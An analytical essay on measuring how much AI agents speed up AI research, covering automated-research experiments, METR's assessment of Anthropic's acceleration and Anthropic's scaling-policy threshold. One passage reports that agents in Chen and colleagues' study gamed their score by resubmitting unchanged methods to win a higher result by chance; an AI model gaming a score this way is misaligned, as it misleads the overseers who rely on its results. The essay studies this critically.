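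In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, one human contribution was easier to isolate. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing the weight of different training examples. Agents with these directions reached a PGR of 0.97, while agents without them settled on similar ideas and reached just under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline. A few vague directions therefore seem to have made a large difference, although chance could explain some of it.

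For most changes, a company won't have such a comparison. It could instead record who chose the question, who proposed the change, who tested it and who decided to adopt it. Readers could then see, for example, that agents tested most changes while people chose most questions, without the company reducing this to a percentage. The company would also need to estimate when people would have found the change without AI. If Google's engineers would have produced the faster Gemini kernel six months later, AlphaEvolve contributed six months of slightly cheaper training and saved the engineers' time.

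### Secrecy about adopted changes

Competitors can use a description of an adopted change to improve their own models. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions from METR's report in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. OpenAI likewise says it balances transparency about automated research against protecting security and proprietary information. It publishes figures that show a rising number of experiments, but not how many agent-made changes entered a core training run.

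Companies have a strong commercial reason to keep the content of a change secret, but a weaker one to withhold a yearly count of changes by origin and size. A competitor would learn little from knowing that agents proposed four of twenty adopted changes. Outsiders would still need a way to check the count, because companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's share. Crediting AI can impress investors, while crediting people can make a company seem further from the point at which its own safety rules require stricter precautions. Anthropic gave METR data attributing progress to specific staff, as well as internal documents on autonomous research contributions, so an outside evaluator could plausibly check a sample of the counted changes without publishing them.

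## Whether AI makes discoveries from start to finish

Even a complete list of adopted changes would not show whether AI could do research without people. To do so, AI would have to make end-to-end discoveries, which means doing every part of the work itself. The researcher's project on half-solved tasks has four such parts.

| Part | In her project |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | She decides that wasted effort in reinforcement learning is worth several weeks of work |
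| Forming the idea | She suspects that half-solved tasks teach a model most |
| Doing the work | She writes the code, trains two models and compares them |
| Judging the result | She checks that the gain is real, that nobody has found it before and that it is large enough to matter |

A result can pass one of the checks in the last row and fail another. For example, if half-solved tasks saved 0.01 per cent of training time, the finding might be correct and new but not worth the extra code.

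In most reported cases, AI did not do every part of the research. Anthropic called its weak-to-strong experiment the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project end to end, but people supplied the problem and the scoring, as they did with AlphaEvolve. It is still unknown whether the agents would have picked a good problem or recognized a good result without a score.

### Questions from two unpublished papers

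Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no such score. They gave the agents the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

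One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for analysing tables has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and GPUs for its experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote full papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts. This was better than most colleagues expected. Before the runs, nine of eleven had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors.

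The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but the evidence did not support the conclusions. In the detector project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they all failed, concluded that no such signal could work. In the personality project, the agent picked the traits by hand and measured them mainly by counting typical words. Because it had trained the model on text full of such words, the measure may have been circular.

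The agents also gave up on their best ideas too early. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried another, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both agents finished with over half of their budget for model use unspent.

A separate AI reviewer read the agents' drafts repeatedly, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, and the result doesn't show that AI can already judge research.

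Two failures are weak evidence about how often agents fail. Agents that could answer half of all such questions would still fail two in a row a quarter of the time. But neither paper came close to acceptance, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made most of the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the detector question in OpenAI's own agent software. It spent its money differently, using the whole budget in just over two days, mostly before it had scaled up a promising approach.

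The design may also have made the agents look worse than they are. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had reasons to prefer their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and could not instead report that they had found nothing. Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's strongest model, and no person tried the same questions in six days. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Their result is good evidence that mid-2026 agents could fail badly at open-ended research while doing the engineering well, but it does not provide a reliable success rate.

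### Agents' methods and 28 researchers' ideas

Agents do much better when people supply the scoring method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small models, such as stating falsehoods under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

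The score is the share of the gap that a method closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. It combines results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which rewards methods that improve all of them. For example, closing 40 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another gives 20 per cent, while closing 50 per cent on one and nothing on the other gives zero. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

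For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, do not treat this as a direct comparison because the conditions were so different.

| For each behaviour | Researchers | Agents |
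|---|---|---|
| Ideas tested | About 4 | About 150 |
| Time allowed | Up to 8 hours per idea | Up to 48 hours for a team of five |
| Chance to improve an idea after seeing its score | No | Yes |

Feedback matters most for an idea that almost works. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. A researcher who had seen such a result might have fixed the method in an afternoon. On the other four behaviours, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea. At a steady pace of 150 methods in 48 hours, they would have tried about 27 methods in that time, compared with roughly four human ideas.

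Reporting the best of 150 attempts also rewards luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved their scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

The experiment is better evidence about what a large, cheap search can do than about whether agents or researchers have better ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher. At those prices, a company can afford to test many mediocre ideas if each test takes half an hour, but not if each takes a month on thousands of chips.

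Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference in seven repeated runs, and most of the variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. In the weak-to-strong experiment, however, different starting directions had seemed to help a great deal. The agents in Chen and colleagues' runs had all read the same survey of published methods, which may have given them enough direction already.

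People still had to decide what to measure, and their choice strongly affected the results. In one run, Chen and colleagues scored agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads. The best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 per cent on a related one. On another related benchmark, it made the model worse, widening the gap by 12 per cent.

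### Anthropic's test of the next step

Choosing what to do next is a smaller decision than choosing a research question, but researchers make it many times a day. Anthropic looked through its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, for instance while investigating why a training run kept crashing. It showed models only the work before the detour and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge that was shown how the session ended then chose between the model's step and the researcher's.

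The judge preferred the step proposed by Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51 per cent of the time, and the step proposed by Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments at which its researchers chose poorly, so these figures do not show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than the researchers. When Anthropic checked the judge for bias on 127 cases in which the human step was strong, the judge preferred the models' steps only about 20 per cent of the time.

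This kind of selection would favour a model even if it were no better than the researcher. Suppose the model and the researcher each independently pick a good step 70 per cent of the time, and the judge picks at random when both steps are good or both are bad. The judge would prefer the model's step 85 per cent of the time when the researcher chose badly and 35 per cent of the time when she chose well. Across all moments, it would prefer the model's step 50 per cent of the time, as it should when the two are equally good.

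A fair overall figure for Anthropic would depend on how common detours are. If a tenth of all moments were detours and the rest were strong, the rates of 64 and 20 per cent would average 24 per cent. The model would win more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the moments were detours. Many real decisions are probably neither detours nor strong, so neither sample represents them.

The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage. Every model faced the same 129 moments, so the choice of moments does not by itself explain why Mythos Preview won about 17 more of them than Opus 4.5. Anthropic reasonably calls this an early signal of better judgement. But the judge compared proposals that nobody carried out, and a person had already chosen the problem in every session.

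### Peer review as a yardstick

Acceptance at a conference seems to be independent evidence that a result is correct, new and valuable. Kirgis and colleagues describe two AI systems that met this standard in 2025. The makers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, an AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and they withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported that the main ACL conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to the reviewers.

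An acceptance depends partly on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

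NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line, and a reviewer with a few hours may not establish whether a finding is correct or new. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about research that looks compelling but contains errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. This could happen even if the AI was not trying to deceive anyone. In fields where results are hard to check, acceptance by reviewers would be weak protection against such errors.

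Replacing human reviewers with AI does not solve the problem. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, one outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, while other AI reviews were far more critical. Both agents gave the favourable review too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Having experts grade work on a question they have studied for months is a better check, but it takes them days per paper.

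### The dispute over an enzyme system

A recent case from biology shows how hard it can be to establish that a result is new. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched DNA sequences for 21 hours, and one found short repeating pieces of DNA beside the gene for a known type of enzyme. People gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* adds that these people had asked the agents for interesting new examples of this type of enzyme. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

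Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same system for four years without publishing. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said the team had shared key findings with Claude while using it for their work, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and knew of no earlier published description. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

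If Claude had learned of the pattern from Mestre's team, finding it would not count as a discovery. If it had not, Claude showed real ability, but science only got the result sooner than Mestre would have published it. Searching the literature cannot establish which happened. The same problem arises in AI research because companies keep many of their training methods secret. An agent at one company might invent a method that a competitor has already used for a year.

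### Incremental work and rare ideas

If AI progress comes mostly from incremental work rather than rare ideas, as Anthropic believes, agents can speed it up without making any end-to-end discoveries. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work than before. OpenAI gave an example in July, when it said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. However, Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page document about GPT-5.6 does not mention this contribution.

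Kirgis and colleagues reply that agents cannot find good hypotheses, or recognise a dead end, just by raising a score. Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that researchers will hand entire projects to agents, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could not carry out an entire project. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If most of it is improving well-defined scores, their agents failed at something that companies rarely need.

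Anthropic also suggests that research judgement may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. The next-step test gives this some support. But Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) warns that when AI takes over what seemed to be the hard part of a job, another part often becomes the bottleneck, and people are bad at predicting which. Anthropic accepts that larger models and more data may never produce the judgement of a great researcher, in which case getting past that limit might take a rare idea from a person.

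If AI speeds up only small improvements, its effect on overall progress depends on how much of that progress they account for. Suppose small improvements account for 80 per cent of a year's progress and rare ideas for 20 per cent. If AI triples the rate of small improvements and does nothing for rare ideas, progress becomes 2.6 times as fast. If the shares are reversed, it becomes only 1.4 times as fast.

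Both results assume that small improvements never run out. Suppose instead that a big idea arrives every six years and makes six years' worth of small improvements possible. If AI helps people find these three times as fast, they finish in two years and then wait four years for the next big idea. Progress over the full six years is no faster than before, although a measurement taken in the first two years would show that it had tripled. Progress would be faster overall if cheaper experiments also made the next big idea arrive sooner, which could happen even if a person still had to think of it.

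## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much of that is due to AI

One can estimate AI's overall contribution by checking whether a company's models are improving faster than they used to, rather than by counting individual contributions. If they are, one can then account for other causes, such as more computing power, and estimate how much of the speedup is due to AI. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

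### Capability indices as a measure of pace

A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to the maximum. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, for instance with this formula:

expected share of correct answers = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

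*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half of the answers right. Because some models are tested on both old and new benchmarks, the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they share no benchmark.

If progress has sped up, the line through the scores gets steeper. Suppose a company's models gained 15 points a year until October 2025 and 28.5 points a year afterwards. Progress would then have sped up by a factor of 1.9 (28.5/15). But a line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so a good fit doesn't by itself show that the bend is real. Epoch AI therefore fitted several kinds of curve to its four capability measures and compared how well each predicted data not used to fit it, because a curve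 that merely follows chance variation will usually predict such data badly.

A more basic problem is that index points may not be equal steps. Under the formula, a gain in capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer. Going from 50 to 67 per cent on a benchmark doubles the odds, as does going from 98 to 99 per cent. The index treats these as equal gains by convention, but the second may be harder to achieve or much less useful. If each recent point in the example represented only 53 per cent as much real improvement as an earlier one, there would have been no acceleration.

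The formula also makes an index unreliable when models score close to the maximum, because a one-point error there can count as much as a 17-point error in the middle of the scale. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

The measured acceleration also depends on which benchmarks an index uses. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's own index. If models have improved faster at coding than at mathematics, the same models could show a larger acceleration on the AECI. Todd would watch the AECI most closely because coding skill matters more for speeding up AI research. That choice suits his purpose, but an emphasis on coding would make the AECI a poorer guide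 to AI progress in general.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. The team also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, and data on how much more efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become. According to a passage that Zvi quotes, two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers on the subject met METR frequently, collected data and gave feedback. Their help made the data easier to understand, but it also gave Anthropic's researchers many chances to influence how METR interpreted the data.

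METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR does not seem to have expected what it found. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, includes METR's reasons for thinking a large acceleration would be surprising: research has diminishing returns and depends on computing power, so other inputs would probably have to grow a great deal to speed it up. Zvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's conclusion is a little more credible because it went against such expectations.

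### The estimate of 1.9 times

METR estimates that since October 2025, AECI scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's simpler statement of this estimate, that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

METR gives three ranges around its estimates, and each allows for a different kind of uncertainty.

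| Range | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95 per cent confidence interval around 1.9, under METR's main analysis |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Estimates from other ways of analysing the scores |
| 1.3 to 3 | Values that would not surprise METR, given all its evidence |

The second range weakens the estimate most, because at least one alternative analysis finds almost no acceleration. The third range is a judgement about Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. METR is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader or vaguer work.

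Anthropic had published lower estimates shortly before. According to Zvi, it put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in the system card (a developer's description of a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and at about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Because the first figure was a lower bound and each later estimate drew on more recent models, the rise from 1.5 to METR's 1.9 doesn't mean that progress sped up by a quarter in six weeks.

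The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* calls the unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. They matter because a company's released models can lag behind what it has already built. In September, Naam argued that the rate of progress had not kept climbing. Zvi accepts that the public models alone could support a similar reading, in which progress jumped once with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at its old rate, but he thinks the internal models rule this out.

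METR's data contradict the claim that Anthropic's progress returned to its old rate after a single jump. They are weaker evidence against Naam's claim, because METR's headline figure compares only two periods and would also be about 1.9 if the rate had doubled in late 2025 and then stayed level. METR does mention signs that some growth rates have risen further recently.

A fair estimate that includes unreleased models also has to use the same kind of date for every model. Suppose an analyst dates older models by their release and the newest by the end of training, two months before they could have been released. Progress that took 14 months from release to release would seem to have taken 12, and a true acceleration of 1.63 times would look like 1.9 times.

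The result changes most when METR includes models from all developers, which lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which could have inflated the earlier scores in the combined data and made 1.4 too low. A company that starts behind its rivals can also accelerate by catching up, even if the industry's best models improve no faster than before. Because 1.9 is an estimate for one company, the industry as a whole may have sped up much less.

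### Training compute and other causes

Anthropic uses more training compute than it used to, but this can explain why progress has sped up only if compute has started to grow faster. Suppose every doubling of training compute adds five index points. If compute doubles every six months, it adds a steady ten points a year. To add 20 points a year, it would have to double every three months. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this without the compute records, but METR had access to the relevant data, and the question is simpler than most of those it had to answer.

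The finding doesn't rule out other causes. Anthropic may have hired more researchers, found better data, run more experiments or discovered a training method that made further progress easier. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that hiring, new data or a breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.) This is a good argument against anything that improves models only once, since a one-time gain doesn't make later progress faster. It is weaker against a new method that takes years to exploit. For example, Epoch AI traced an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which companies kept improving long after the first one appeared.

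METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. These views are hard to combine with a constant rate of progress. Suppose progress ran at 1.9 times its old rate throughout the year, while AI's share of the extra 0.9 rose from 30 to 80 per cent. The part due to other causes would then have shrunk from 0.63 to 0.18, while AI's part grew by the same amount. This could have happened if, for instance, Anthropic had used up the easiest gains from a new method. Or the rate may have risen during the year, so that 1.9 is an average of a lower figure in late 2025 and a higher one by October 2026.

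### What "80 per cent of the acceleration" means

METR's figure of 80 per cent is a guess based on evidence, not a calculation, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. METR could draw on interviews, staff numbers, data attributing progress to particular people, and records of what agents cost and did. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the number. Staff reports of twelvefold gains add little to the evidence.

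Any estimate that relies partly on ruling out other explanations also risks crediting AI with the effects of causes the evaluator overlooked. METR says it may have made this error by giving too little weight to factors other than AI.

The phrase also has several possible meanings. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, one can divide the extra 0.9 into shares for AI and everything else. Or one can treat AI and the other causes as separate factors that multiply to 1.9, so that if AI's share is 80%, its factor is 1.9 to the power of 0.8.

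| Quantity | If shares add | If factors multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate with only AI's contribution added | 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 | 1.9^0.8 = 1.67 |
| Old rate with only the other causes added | 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 | 1.9^0.2 = 1.14 |
| Current rate divided by the rate without AI's contribution | 1.9/1.18 = 1.61 | 1.9/1.14 = 1.67 |

The last row comes closest to measuring uplift, because it compares actual progress with progress without AI's contribution to the acceleration. AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7, depending on the interpretation. The true uplift would be slightly higher if AI was already helping before October 2025, because the old rate would include that help.

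The figure is also different from AI's share of all progress. If shares add, AI's 0.72 is 38 per cent of the current rate of 1.9, and the other 62 per cent would have happened without AI. This doesn't mean that agents did 38 per cent of the research on their own, because METR found that AI still helps mainly by assisting people.

The uncertainty about the acceleration is much larger than the difference between these readings. If the true acceleration was 1.3-fold and AI caused 80 per cent of it, AI alone would have raised the old rate by a factor of about 1.2 on either reading. If the acceleration was threefold, the factor would be 2.4 or 2.6, depending on the reading.

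A 1.67-fold speedup in progress also gives a rough check on estimates of researchers' productivity. Under Greenblatt's rule, with computing power held constant, researchers would have to work about 2.5 times as fast to produce it. That figure matches Kwa's central estimate from the growth in Anthropic's code and is far below the twelvefold gain that staff reported. The agreement with Kwa is encouraging, but both figures have wide margins of error, Kwa's applies to an earlier period, and the exponent in Greenblatt's rule is a guess.

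### The redacted evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. But Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe.

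The redactions matter more because the evidence is unclear. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The conclusion that progress had roughly doubled is the view of most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the project. An outsider can't tell what the others believed, or whether a different group of experts would have agreed with them.

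Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also withdrew from a planned review of how it divides computing power between safety and capability work, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR's report therefore doesn't verify Anthropic's own figures on that split. METR acknowledges that it has a conflict of interest, since criticising redactions could make companies less willing to give it access in future.

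McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had been completely free to reach them. He stood by the redactions, though he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands in relation to its policy.

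His agreement is useful evidence because he can see what Anthropic removed, but it is not independent confirmation, since METR's estimates rely on Anthropic's data. A second evaluator with access to the full report could check whether METR interpreted the ambiguous evidence reasonably, without revealing that evidence to competitors.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the set of rules by which it ties stronger precautions to more dangerous abilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises a threshold in the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets it when both of these conditions hold:

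1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

According to Rodriguez, by the time Anthropic reaches this point, it plans to have better protected its models against theft and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. A threshold based on speed also covers the danger that AI could speed up research substantially before it can do all of it, which METR (2026) had accused Anthropic of overlooking in its February risk report.

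In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had produced a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

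In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR wrote that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. A figure of 1.97 is below 2, so the public wording could be accurate and still give readers the wrong impression.

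In early November, in a filing ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra believes it has already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, so her view is an interpretation of the public evidence and of Anthropic's policy.

The dispute is partly about the numbers. If we treat METR's confidence interval as a rough probability distribution around 1.9, the chance that the growth rate had more than doubled is about 40 per cent. The data therefore don't settle whether it had, and someone has to decide how sure Anthropic must be before the precautions apply. A company that waits until it is 95 per cent confident could pass the threshold many months before it acts.

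The policy's wording also leaves room for disagreement. Its baseline is the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR compares recent growth with an average from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest sustained rate was 10 per cent above that average, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.73. METR also mentions reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, and correcting for that would lower the ratio too. The threshold refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

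It is also unclear how much of the doubling AI has to cause. On a stricter reading, AI alone must double the old rate. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, total progress then has to be 2.25 times as fast as before if the contributions of AI and other causes are added, or 2.4 times as fast if they are multiplied. On a looser reading, which fits Cotra's summary better, a doubling counts as long as AI is plausibly its main cause.

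On the other hand, a company could meet the threshold sooner because the wording is "observes or expects". A company that measures 1.9 and expects the rate to keep rising arguably meets the first condition already. On this reading, Anthropic's statement that it may imminently meet the threshold is close to an admission that it has. Cotra's conclusion seems more defensible than the claim that the threshold clearly hasn't been met, though the published evidence is inconclusive.

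### Whether faster progress keeps speeding itself up

A doubling of the pace does not imply that it will double again. Better AI can speed up research, but further improvements may also get harder to find. Suppose the next ten index points take eight months, and each ten-point gain makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each gain requires 1.2 times as much research as the last, the following two gains take 6.4 and 5.1 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If each requires 1.8 times as much, they take 9.6 and 11.5 months, and progress slows even though AI speeds up research more with each gain.

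Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into stages. More capable models provide more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. He takes METR's result as strong evidence for the first stage, since a moderate rise in capability seems to have added a lot of labour. He therefore expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before. But he raises only moderately the probability he gives to progress then continuing to accelerate on a fixed amount of computing power.

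For the second stage, Davidson argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. Whether it does depends on how tight a bottleneck those claims describe. If labour and computing power have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour can at most double research output. Five times as much labour would raise output 1.67-fold, which is also AI's contribution according to METR's figures if the contributing factors multiply. METR's result is therefore compatible with a compute limit that Anthropic would soon reach. Davidson himself thinks it plausible that a shortage of computing power will begin to matter later.

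He also points out that people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration still have to explain it. If AI did not cause it, something else, such as the recent gains from reinforcement learning, made research effort more productive. That would strengthen the last stage of the loop, because a given amount of effort now yields more progress than people had thought. This argument holds only if the acceleration is real and does not come from extra effort of another kind, such as a large increase in staff.

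METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. But comparing growth before and after October 2025 can't establish that the acceleration compounds. Better evidence would be a growth rate that keeps rising over several more models, measured on benchmarks those models haven't saturated.

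## Why combined ratios mislead, and what a report should state

Six figures from 2026 describe AI's contribution at Anthropic. METR estimated the last one from Anthropic's data, and the others come from the company or its staff.

| Quantity | Figure | Date | Unit | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 times | April to June | Merged lines per person per day | 2024, or several years from 2021 |
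| Share of code that Claude writes | Over 80% | May | Merged lines | All lines merged that month |
| Self-reported productivity | About 4 times | March | Median estimate of one's own output | The same kind of work without AI models |
| Self-reported productivity | About 12 times | October | Average estimate of one's own productivity | Work without AI |
| Share of work that Claude leads | 26% | August | Rated research and development work | All rated work (under 1% in February) |
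| Pace of capability growth | 1.9 times | Year to October | Index points per year | Anthropic's pace before October 2025 |

All six can be true at once. Claude can write most of the code but lead only a quarter of the work, because people still direct much of the writing. Code can grow eightfold while researchers' output grows less, because coding is only part of their job. Their output can also grow faster than progress, because progress depends on computing power too. The two productivity figures are true only as records of what staff answered, and staff may have misjudged their own gains.

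Multiplying the rise in code (8×), the March productivity estimate (4×) and the pace of growth (1.9×) gives about 61, but the result is meaningless. Extra code is one reason people get more done, which is one reason models improve faster, so the product counts much of the same help three times. Multiplication works only when the units cancel. Lines per engineer times the number of engineers gives lines, and lines times progress per line would give progress. Nobody has published progress per line, and it has probably fallen. If Anthropic had kept the same number of engineers, eight times the code and 1.9 times the progress would mean that progress per line had fallen to about a quarter of its earlier level.

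Averaging 80 and 26 per cent gives a meaningless 53 per cent, because the 80 per cent is a share of lines of code and the 26 per cent is a share of rated work. The figures also come from different dates, and staff roughly doubled their estimates of their own productivity within a few months. Combining March's fourfold gain with October's pace therefore mixes the effects of different models.

Even a single figure can change meaning when people repeat it. The Next Web's headline on Anthropic's June essay said that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, while The Decoder reported over 90 per cent, a figure that includes throwaway scripts. Kwa measures the eightfold rise against 2021 to 2024, which is neither of the two baselines Anthropic uses. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays of runtime as "more than three days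 of research output".

### Changes in the mix of tasks

An average can fall even when each of its components rises. In this invented example, agents get better at both easy and hard tasks, but their average performance falls because staff respond by giving them more of the hard ones.

| Tasks | Success before | Success after | Share of tasks before | Share of tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 80% | 30% |
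| Hard | 40% | 55% | 20% | 70% |
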